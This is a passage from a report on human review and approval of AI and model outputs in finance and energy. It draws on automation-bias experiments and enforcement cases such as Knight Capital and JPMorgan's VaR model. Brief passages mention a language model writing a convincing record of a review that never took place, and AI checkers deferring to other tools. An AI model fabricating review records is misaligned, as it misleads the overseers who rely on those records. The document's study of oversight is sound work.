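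After the correction, the model forecasts 2.9 million MMBtu. The fuel manager changes its assumptions one at a time to see which could change the decision. If a month 3°C colder raises the forecast by only 2%, she needn't spend long on the weather. But if a 10% fall in electricity prices cuts the forecast to 2.2 million, Calder could end up with 700,000 MMBtu it doesn't need, and reselling that gas at a loss of $1 per MMBtu would cost it $700,000. Reviewers can't see this risk in a single figure, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing them a range.

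Unusual cases include the highest and lowest results, results close to a limit, and conditions missing from the training data. The fuel manager should ask, for example, whether that data included a storm like the one that froze Texas gas wells in February 2021. She should also look for results that contradict each other, such as a day when the station generates more electricity than the day before but burns much less gas.

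Reviewers seem to do better when they look for contradictions in a model's reasons than when they distrust its output in general. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm. Evaluators made better decisions when they focused their overrides on cases where the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent, but worse ones when they disagreed with it too often. They found the inconsistencies more easily when they could see the algorithm's main reasons.

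The fuel manager then records where her view differed from the model's output, even if the difference has since been resolved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement. If only disagreement requires extra work, a busy reviewer has an incentive to agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that reviewers made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure each time they rejected an AI system's figure. They also changed fewer correct figures by mistake, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

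Finally, she decides whether to approve the whole purchase, limit it or refuse it. Here she limits it, allowing the traders to buy 2.2 million MMBtu now but requiring them to wait for a new forecast on 15 January before buying more. She can do this only if Calder has given her the authority to do something other than approve. EDPS (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as a mistaken assumption about human oversight. If the approval software has no "refuse" button, the earlier review steps may achieve nothing.

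The table shows how a weak review of this forecast might look in the record.

| Step | Weak record | Better record |
|---|---|---|
| Use and version | "Fuel model, latest version" | The version number, the time of the run and "for January gas purchases only" |
| Inputs | A ticked box marked "data checked" | Which inputs she compared, with which sources, and what she found |
| Independent estimate | None, or one saved after she opened the forecast | "At most 3.72 million", saved at 9.10; forecast opened at 9.25 |
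| Assumptions | The developer's own tests, pasted in | The fall in electricity prices that would change the purchase, and its cost |
| Unusual cases | A few ordinary days | The coldest day, the days with contradictory results, and what explained them |
| Disagreements | None in two years of monthly forecasts | The model's 3.9 million against her limit, the cause and the correction |
| Decision | "Approved" | "Approved for 2.2 million MMBtu; new forecast due 15 January" |

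A thin record leaves the signer little to defend herself with, even if her review was careful. A full record can also mislead, because a language model can write a convincing account of a review that never took place. Stein warns that a record that merely reproduces AI-generated reasoning keeps the form of a review but weakens its function. The signer should write her own notes, even if they are short and untidy.

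### How often reviewers catch errors

Beck and colleagues tested a task close to checking a financial report. They gave 2,784 people online ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure they said an AI system had extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models make. Reviewers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that broke the definitions shown at the bottom of the screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no clear difference, but people who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors.

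The reviewers were members of the public, and someone who works with emissions data would probably do better on the definitions. But professionals also seem likely to find a mistyped number more easily than a correctly typed number that measures the wrong thing. The experiment may overstate how alert reviewers are at work, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and someone who finds one error in a hundred figures has less reason to expect another.

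Professional reviewers can miss serious errors even when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the company claiming the debt, typically because the debtor never responded. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements. The audit found that 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim made too late, and another 10% should have led to a smaller award. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had major defects, but the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined.

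The same researchers then asked 66 law students to review cases with a limit of ten minutes each. About half had an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages behind it. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 26% less time. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but the gains were larger than the losses.

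This result should apply well to checking a document against a list of requirements, as an engineer does with an oil-spill plan. It is less relevant to forecasts, because no passage in a file can prove that a forecast of next January's gas price is right. The students were also new to the work and had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys.

Wrong advice from a model can lead experts to abandon a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 cases, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. Good advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29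 cases. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Stein's paper reviews similar research and reports no new experiment. In other clinical studies, automated advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In a large randomised trial, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations helped little, as biased advice that included them still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the advice would do more harm than good on average once 20% to 30% of it was biased.

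Clinicians in such studies usually judge a case in minutes, as a trader or a control-room operator might. An engineer with two weeks and all the underlying data has a better chance of correcting a mistaken first impression.

Reviewers may also find some kinds of error more believable than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers marked an exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The page showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was either 8 or 2. When it was 8, their marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 if it supposedly came from AI. The paper's regression gives a larger difference of 0.30 points, or 22%. When the fair mark was 2, the supposed source of the 5 made no significant difference.

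The financial equivalent would be an overcautious model, such as one that scores a sound borrower too low. A reviewer may mistake its harshness for rigour. But the teachers marked one exercise in a survey, with a 50-cent donation to charity as the reward, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a loan officer who answers for her decisions.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested lending and hiring decisions with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The finding applies closely to bank staff, but discrimination is almost invisible in a single application. A bank has to compare thousands of decisions to find it, however carefully staff review each file.

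Financial staff may trust AI too little as well as too much. Moone (2026) writes in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* that some experienced auditors who are unfamiliar with AI may be less inclined to accept information from it. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors follow up fewer warnings from analytical tests they didn't help to develop. By contrast, in a patent valuation experiment described by Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers at companies that use AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from AI. A signer should therefore record why she dismissed a warning as well as why she accepted a result.

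Some of the evidence probably overstates automation bias among competent signers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In a military identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public. Stein's medical evidence shows that experts can still have this bias, so a signer's expertise is a reason to expect fewer missed errors, but not to skip the independent estimate.

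### What slow reviews change

Stein is mainly concerned with reviews of nuclear safety analysis, which can last for months. He says direct evidence is limited because nuclear regulators have only begun to use AI for this work, so he reasons from aviation, medicine and military cases. A long review gives people time to think, includes several layers of checking and requires them to write down their reasons. But if an AI tool has been right for two years, reviewers may stop opening the source documents. They may also lose the skill to do the analysis themselves, and each may assume that someone else has checked.

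Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. The same research found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, while following a procedure didn't have the same effect. This is some of the best evidence for having a named signer. It also suggests that signing helps only if the signer believes she will have to answer for the result, though an experiment lasting an hour or so can't show whether she will still feel accountable by her two-hundredth report.

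Stein recommends that staff regularly do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills. He also recommends that organisations track how often reviewers change AI results, and test reviewers by planting errors without telling them. If the share of planted errors that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 45% in a year, the organisation learns of a possible problem with its reviews that the model's ordinary accuracy figures wouldn't show.

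Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received such a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. But a participant could notice one error and still miss others, so these figures are a weak measure of how many errors people let through.

### What FINRA's filing data show

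FINRA's staff review many communications after a principal has approved them, so their findings show what principals miss. From 2023 to 2025, staff found that 24% of 4,501 communications filed before use and 10% of 172,898 filed after use were non-compliant. If firms obtained a principal's approval before filing, as they must, principals approved roughly 18,000 non-compliant communications.

FINRA counts a filing as non-compliant for any fault, substantive or technical, so the 18,000 figure is not a count of misleading advertisements. The data cover only communications that firms had to file, and they don't show which ones AI drafted.

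New firms, which have to file before use, are a better explanation for the gap between 24% and 10% than principals being more careless with material they file before use. Of the new firms' 1,295 filings, 889, or 69%, were non-compliant. Of the remaining 3,200 pre-use filings, about 190, or 6%, were non-compliant, which is lower than the 10% rate for filings after use.

None of these figures shows how many errors principals prevented, because FINRA staff see only the approved version. Suppose two principals each approve 100 advertisements, and FINRA staff find fault with ten from each. One principal received ten faulty drafts and corrected none, while the other received 60 and corrected 50. Their filing records are identical, but the second principal's review was far more useful.

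A firm would have to keep the drafts to find out what sign-off prevents. An assessor could then judge a random sample of drafts and approved versions against the same standards, without knowing which were which. This comparison would still miss some of the benefit, since employees may write more carefully when they know that a principal will read their work.

### One reviewer and 400 reports

Even a good reviewer catches fewer errors when she has too much to read. Suppose a model drafts 400 reports a week, of which 20 are seriously wrong. One reviewer has 40 hours to check all 400, or six minutes per report.

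If a reviewer has 40 hours to check 400 reports containing 20 errors, she can spend six minutes on each report. At that pace she catches 40% of the errors, finding eight and missing 12. If she instead spends 30 minutes on each of the 80 riskiest reports and leaves the other 320 unread, she catches 80% of the errors in those 80 and none of the rest.

If the 80 riskiest reports contain *n* of the 20 errors, selective review catches 0.8 × *n* of them. Reading everything catches 8, so selective review catches more only if *n* is greater than 10, which means the 80 riskiest reports must contain more than half of the errors.

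| Errors among the 80 reports | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as in a random selection | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 |

The 80 reports are only a fifth of the total, so the firm needs a good way to identify risk. At the break-even point, one in eight of the selected reports is wrong, compared with one in 32 of the others. To do better than break even, a selected report must be more than four times as likely to be wrong as an unselected one. A firm that selects reports by length or by the customer's importance may fall far short of that ratio. It might do better by selecting reports that cover new products, show large changes from last week's figures, or deal with topics on which the model has failed before.

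The calculation treats all 20 errors as equally harmful. If an error in a report to 50,000 customers matters more than one in a note to three, selective review can be worth doing even if the 80 reports contain fewer than half the errors. The catch rates are invented too, and spending five times as long on a report doesn't always double the share of errors a reviewer finds. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, total time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated, though their regression showed some benefit from spending longer. The firm should use planted errors to measure its own catch rates at six and 30 minutes per report.

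It also needs to know how many errors it is missing. Each week, the reviewer could read the 70 riskiest reports and ten chosen at random from the other 330. Suppose those 330 contain ten errors. Over 20 weeks, her 200 randomly chosen reports would include about six errors, and she would catch about five. If she finds about five, selecting reports by risk is hardly worthwhile. If she finds none or one, the selection is probably working, although counts this small can vary by chance.

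People may also be less careful with whatever the system doesn't flag. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined clinicians using a model that withholds some of its predictions. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, or missed problems. If the firm reads only high-risk reports, it shouldn't describe the rest as "cleared".

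Selective review is lawful only if the rule allows unread reports to go out. If the reports are retail communications that need a principal's approval, the firm can't leave 320 of them unread under FINRA's current rule. It could employ five reviewers to spend 30 minutes on each of the 400 reports, and only four errors would pass. It could also issue fewer reports. One reviewer spending 30 minutes on each can review at most 80 a week.

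### AI as a second checker

A second AI system could also check the reports. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a firm's supervisory system, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors them. The reviewer still signs, and she needs to know which errors the second system can find.

When she reads all 400 reports, she misses 12 errors. If an AI checker catches 60% of errors, and the ones it misses are unrelated to the ones she misses, it will catch about seven of those 12 and leave about five.

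But the checker may share a fault with the model that wrote the reports. Suppose eight of the 12 errors come from misreading an accounting rule, and the checker misreads it in the same way. It then misses those eight and catches at most the other four. The checker still catches 60% of all 20 errors, so a test that reported only this rate wouldn't reveal the shared fault.

The reviewer may also work less carefully because she knows the checker is there. If her catch rate falls from 40% to 20%, she misses 16 of 20 errors instead of 12. A checker that catches 60% of those 16 leaves about six, which is still an improvement. A checker that catches only 20% leaves about 13, which is worse than having no checker.

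Worledge and colleagues' trial gives some evidence that people and AI can correct each other. In judging whether a debt claim was in time, unaided students were 78% accurate, the AI assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. Students with the assistant did slightly better than either alone on most requirements, but their advantage over the AI alone was not statistically significant. On one requirement, they were less accurate than the AI alone, at 91% against 93%.

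AI systems can also defer to other software. *Trusting the Tool* finds that language models using a conventional scanning program to look for security flaws in code defer to the program's evidence, though unevenly. A firm that shows its AI checker the drafting model's explanation, or another tool's "no problems found", may therefore get agreement instead of an independent check.

If two reviewers accept the same AI-generated figure, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is correct than if each had extracted the figure from the source. Beck and colleagues note that, for this reason, studies may overestimate quality when they measure it by agreement between reviewers.

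The most useful second check relies on something different from the model. An ordinary program can add up the columns in a report, and a physical limit can show that a forecast is impossible, as it did for Calder's fuel manager. A language model from another company may help, but it may have been trained on much of the same text and repeat the same mistake. The reviewer should finish her own assessment before she sees the results of any second check.

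A firm can measure how often the reviewer and the checker miss the same errors by having each review the same 100 faulty reports separately. Suppose the reviewer misses the errors in 60 reports and the checker misses them in 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 24 reports should get past both of them. If 38 do, they tend to miss the same errors. The faulty reports should include real mistakes the drafting model has made, because a test of swapped digits would mostly measure errors that people already catch.

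## Cases in which approval failed

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss errors, and enforcement cases show other ways approval can fail. Sometimes nobody asks for approval, or the approver lacks the information to judge. In other cases someone overrides the warnings, or the version that runs isn't the one the firm approved. A case can involve more than one of these failures.

### No approval sought: wind farms in South Australia

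In September 2016, storms damaged transmission lines in South Australia, and the whole state lost power. The Australian Energy Regulator later took four wind farm operators to court over protection settings that cut a turbine's output after too many dips in grid voltage in a short time.

The Federal Court of Australia explained in the case against the energy company AGL that an operator could apply such settings only if the grid company and the national market operator, AEMO, had both approved them in writing. *Generator slapped with $1.1 million in penalties for failing to obtain approval*, the law firm Piper Alderman's account of the case against Pacific Hydro, reports that the company ran its turbines on the factory settings and never assessed those settings itself. The judge found that AEMO was therefore making important decisions about the grid's secure limits "on the basis of incomplete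 information".

Pacific Hydro paid A$1.1 million for using unapproved protection settings at a wind farm. The Federal Court of Australia (2020) found that the Snowtown 2 wind farm had used unapproved settings for just over three years, and its operator paid A$1 million. The Hornsdale wind farm used them for about four months, according to the Australian Energy Regulator, and its operator paid A$550,000. Each operator could have avoided the breach by asking the manufacturer for every protection setting and checking the settings against those the Australian Energy Market Operator had approved.

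It is less clear that approval would have prevented the blackout. The New Daily's *Wind farms face stiff penalties for SA blackout* (2021) reports AGL's argument that the regulator had not blamed its systems for the blackout. AGL's side added that AEMO might have approved the original settings anyway, because faults on three lines in quick succession seemed almost unheard of. But the operators broke the rule by not asking for approval, so the regulator didn't have to prove that AEMO would have refused.

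### Approval without information: JPMorgan's risk model

*Value at risk*, or VaR, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, usually a day, at a chosen level of confidence. If a bank's daily VaR is $100 million at 95% confidence, it can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held very large positions in credit derivatives. The market nicknamed the trader behind them the "London Whale". According to the Yale case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit four days in a row. On 30 January it then switched to a new model that appeared to halve its VaR, which brought it back within the limit even though it had not halved its positions.

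JPMorgan's model review group approved the new model knowing that the calculation relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. Dolfing (2024), a consultant, quotes the bank's internal report, published in January 2013, on how staff copied and pasted data from one spreadsheet to another. The report also found that the reviewers had not compared the new model's results with the old one's and had assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate.

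One formula was wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the results would be:

intended: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%

spreadsheet: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The error halved the apparent movement in rates, which made the portfolio look safer. It may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the new model also used a different method. A reviewer who recalculated a single row by hand would have found the error. Reviewers who ran both models side by side would at least have had to give a specific reason for a fall of half, even though a better model can produce a lower figure.

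Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous analysis, argues that the approval process had a deeper flaw because the office proposed the change to the model that measured the office's own compliance. The criticism is fair, because a reviewer should look harder at a change when the people who request it will benefit from a particular result.

The OCC (2013), the US regulator of national banks, put the loss from the trades at more than $6 billion. A correct VaR figure would have shown that the office was still over its limit, but it might not have stopped the trading, since staff disregarded several other risk limits too. Dolfing puts the penalties at $1.02 billion, including $300 million from the OCC. The penalties covered much more than the VaR model. For example, the bank admitted to the SEC that other spreadsheet mistakes had caused large errors in the value of its positions. The SEC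 also found that the unit responsible for checking those values was unequipped for the portfolio's size and complexity.

The change of model also raised the question of regulator approval. Zeissler and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E*, identify the OCC as the investment office's primary regulator. Risk.net's *OCC faces VAR vetting questions over JP Morgan loss* reported questions about whether and when the bank should have told its regulators about the new model. Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure* reproduces a news report of the bank's defence for not telling investors earlier. JPMorgan called the switch an "interim change" that it had reversed before its May filing, so it believed it had no model change to disclose. A record that lists only the current model can still miss one that influenced decisions for months.

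### Warnings overridden: Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box, which created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

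The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader checked the value in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of −1 instead of about $7,684. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the mistaken number of units with a minus sign, but also the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

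A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the top 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists 65 of these as hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and the rest as soft blocks. The soft block on the basket's total value should have been the most useful warning, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. Without scrolling down, the trader clicked a button that overrode all the soft blocks at once. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

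The hard blocks had already stopped orders worth $248 billion, and later controls blocked or suspended another $170 billion. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, as several European indices fell sharply, and lost $48 million.

The people monitoring the orders did little to help. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders but escalated none. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

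Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident. The trader was careless to accept a total of $196 billion, but a confirmation box is a weak control because the person confirming the order already believes it is right. Citigroup could have required a colleague to enter the intended value separately for any basket over $100 million, the level of the existing soft block.

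The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, calls the case the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately but never following an order through all of them. It considered the failings worse because its supervisors and Citigroup's risk and compliance staff had repeatedly warned about weak trading controls.

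Citigroup had already had a problem with alerts in May 2018, when a desk tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring staff saw the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but didn't notice the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. Citigroup was left with two million shares bought at an inflated price and lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or link related orders.

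### The wrong version: Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital's router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

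The eighth server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that stopped this code once it had filled an order, and had not retested the code. The new software reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with that switch reached the eighth server on 1 August, the server ran the old code, which kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

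From about 8.01 that morning until the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display limits and couldn't stop orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

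The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the event. A limit that automatically stopped orders would have reduced the loss even if the technicians never understood the cause. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first action under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### The certificate Knight's chief executive signed

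Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate under the market access rule. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, rather than that the firm's controls and procedures complied. The SEC found that this was an accidental drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar mistake.

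The wording made the certificate defective, but the review behind it was a bigger problem. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was also incomplete, and the chief executive knew before signing that staff were still revising it. Correct wording would not have prevented the router's failure in August, because the certificate would have relied on the same review.

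This approval was therefore also based on too little information. Before signing, a chief executive should ask which systems the review left out and what would stop each remaining system if it began to send bad orders, because a list of working controls can't show either.

### Two Sigma's editable models

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses models to trade clients' money. In an order of January 2025, the SEC found that Two Sigma employees had recognised by March 2019 that staff could change the models without authorisation, but that the firm did not fix the weakness until August 2023. Meanwhile, a researcher changed more than a dozen models, and Two Sigma made trades it would not otherwise have made. Anyone who had reviewed one of those models before the changes would have had no reason to think it now behaved differently.

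The changes improved the performance of some funds and worsened that of others. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that did worse, and paid $90 million in penalties. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. Requiring a colleague to release each new parameter would probably have stopped the researcher. An automatic alert whenever a live parameter changed would have exposed the problem sooner.

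In September 2025 prosecutors charged the researcher, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley, he allegedly made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones after Two Sigma discovered them. These are allegations in an indictment, not findings by a court.

### A battery that no longer matched its approval

The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery in South Australia, earns money by being ready to help stabilise the grid when the grid's frequency moves away from 50 hertz. Its *droop* setting determines how strongly it responds, and a lower percentage means a stronger response. When the battery was registered with AEMO, its operator and AEMO agreed on a droop of 1.7%.

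On 23 July 2019 Tesla, which helped to operate the battery, updated its firmware, the software built into the equipment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022) records that the update changed the droop to 3.7%. For a given movement in frequency, the battery could then provide only this share of the agreed response:

1.7 ÷ 3.7 = 46%

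The owner continued to offer the full service because it didn't know about the change. It had not identified firmware updates as a risk to these settings and didn't test the battery afterwards. Under its compliance programme, it examined the battery's performance only after a serious disturbance on the grid. One came on 9 October, when a power station in Queensland failed unexpectedly. The battery helped to restore the frequency but delivered less than the owner had promised. AEMO analysed the event and told the owner on 12 November, and the correct setting was back two days later.

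During those months AEMO paid the owner A$6.4 million for the service. The owner later repaid A$3.4 million, or 53%, close to the share of the response that the battery couldn't provide. The court also imposed an agreed penalty of A$900,000. The owner now checks the effects of firmware updates and tests the battery's response at least once a week unless a disturbance has already tested it.

A test straight after the update would have revealed the fault within hours. The court accepted that a regulator can hardly detect this kind of breach until the grid needs the service, when it is too late to prevent it. The reliability of the original approval therefore depended on how well the owner checked later changes.

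At Knight, Two Sigma and Hornsdale, someone needed to compare what was running with what the firm or the market operator had approved. Software can do this by calculating a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved version. At Knight, one of the eight servers would have had a different fingerprint. The comparison has to cover parameters and settings as well as code, or it would miss the changes at Two Sigma and Hornsdale. It can't detect errors in the approved version itself, so JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet would have passed.

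The Australian cases were about equipment settings, and the Spanish sanctions against electricity-trading bots were about trading strategies. AI-generated analysis was not at issue in any of them, so they don't show how a regulator would treat an engineer who sealed an AI-drafted study without checking it.

### Whom the regulators punished

| Case | How approval failed | Control most likely to have helped | Penalty on the firm |
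|---|---|---|---|
| Three South Australian wind farms | No approval sought | Comparing factory settings with approved settings | A$2.65 million in total |
| JPMorgan | Approval without information | Running the old and new models side by side | $1.02 billion for all its failings |
| Citigroup | Warnings overridden | Hard block on the basket's total value | £61.6 million |
| Knight Capital | Wrong version; certificate based on an incomplete review | Second check of all eight servers | $12 million |
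| Two Sigma | Wrong version | Locked parameters that a colleague must release | $90 million |
| Hornsdale battery | Wrong version | Test after every firmware update | A$900,000 |

Regulators imposed all these penalties on firms. Knight was the only respondent in the SEC's case over its losses, even though its chief executive had signed the defective certificate. Neither of the two Citigroup notices includes a fine for the trader or a senior manager. These documents don't rule out dismissals, lost bonuses or separate proceedings, but they show that a regulator can find a faulty signature or a careless click and still penalise only the employer.

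Authorities did pursue some individuals, mainly over alleged dishonesty, but none of the cases described here concerned the approval of a faulty model. Wu faces fraud charges. American prosecutors charged two former JPMorgan traders in 2013 with hiding losses by misstating the value of their positions, then dropped the case in 2017. In 2016 the FCA fined Achilles Macris, who had run the investment office's international business, £792,900 for failing to be open with the regulator.

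These cases offer little evidence that a named signer will be punished if an approval goes wrong, but more evidence that a signature helps investigators find out what happened. Because Knight's chief executive and eight colleagues had signed, the SEC could establish what they believed and what they had received. In the Hornsdale judgment, by contrast, the agreed facts identify no employee whose job was to test the battery after an update. Naming one might have prevented the breach, because that person would have known they were responsible for the test.

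Punishing an honest signer isn't always useful either. A penalty on Knight's chief executive might have led others to read their certificates more carefully, but it would not have put a limit on the router. Firms can fix that kind of fault and often have a strong financial reason to. Knight lost about 38 times as much in the market as it paid in penalties. At Citigroup, however, the fines of roughly $78 million were larger than the trading loss.

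People who sign approvals may still fear for their jobs or licences, and the research Stein cites suggests that people who feel personally accountable make fewer errors. Six well-known cases can't test this effect or show how often regulators act against individuals, since some regulators, such as professional boards, discipline people rather than firms.

### The errors that never reach a regulator

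Enforcement records omit almost every error that an approval caught. Suppose a firm releases new code 200 times a year, and the technician who installs it misses a server in 11 of those releases. A second technician catches ten of the mistakes, and the other causes a loss. The check caught 91% of the mistakes, but the public record would contain only the one it missed. It would omit the ten that were caught and the 189 releases that needed no correction. For this reason, nobody can use cases like Knight's to estimate how often approval fails.

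Citigroup's case is unusual because the FCA recorded what the controls stopped. They blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the original $444 billion in orders, or 94%. Reporting only the $1.4 billion of sales would obscure the fact that several controls worked, although an important one was missing.

The records also depend on hindsight and negotiation. A second check looks like an obvious precaution once investigators know that the eighth server caused the loss, but beforehand it was one of many precautions Knight might have taken. Most of these cases ended in settlements or agreed penalties, so no court tested competing accounts of the facts at a full trial.

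A firm needs its own record of refusals, corrections and near misses to know whether its approvals work. It should also ask whether each fault it records could occur elsewhere. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk was still using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and ten months later the router sent them.

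## How long approval takes and whether rules keep pace with technology

Knight Capital had ten months between its first costly trading error and the one that nearly destroyed it. Changing a rule after a failure usually takes much longer, and until the rule changes, approvers have to apply tests written for older technology. Regulators can also take from a few weeks to several years to approve a firm's individual models.

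### How long regulators take to approve one model

Insurance has one of the clearest time limits for approval. Under Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' capital, an insurer needs its supervisor's permission to calculate its capital requirement with its own model. The supervisor must decide within six months of receiving a complete application. According to ACPR's *Internal model*, the French supervisor first tells the applicant whether its application is complete, within 30 days for a single insurer and 45 days for a group.

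Suppose a French insurer applies on 1 March, and on 30 March the ACPR tells it that a validation report is missing. The insurer sends a complete application on 15 May, so the six months end on 15 November. If the ACPR decides that day, it has met its limit, but the insurer has waited eight and a half months. The wait can be longer if the ACPR wants the model adjusted, because the insurer can ask it to suspend the six-month period while the insurer makes the changes.

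The six-month limit also leaves out preparation. British insurers could apply formally from April 2015, and that December the PRA announced that it had approved 19 models, but supervisors had spent several years examining drafts by then. Six months is therefore probably enough only for the last stage of getting an insurer's first model approved.

EU law gives bank supervisors from different countries six months to agree on a cross-border banking group's application. Actual waits seem to have been longer. Thiele's *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes* reports that banks faced lead times of 12 to 18 months or more for approval of changes to their credit-risk models. This figure comes from a consultancy's blog, so it is only a rough guide.

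Inspections caused some of the delay. CeFPro Connect reports that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 74 model investigations in the year before it announced a reform. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes* adds that banks might have to run their old and new models in parallel for long periods while they waited for approval.

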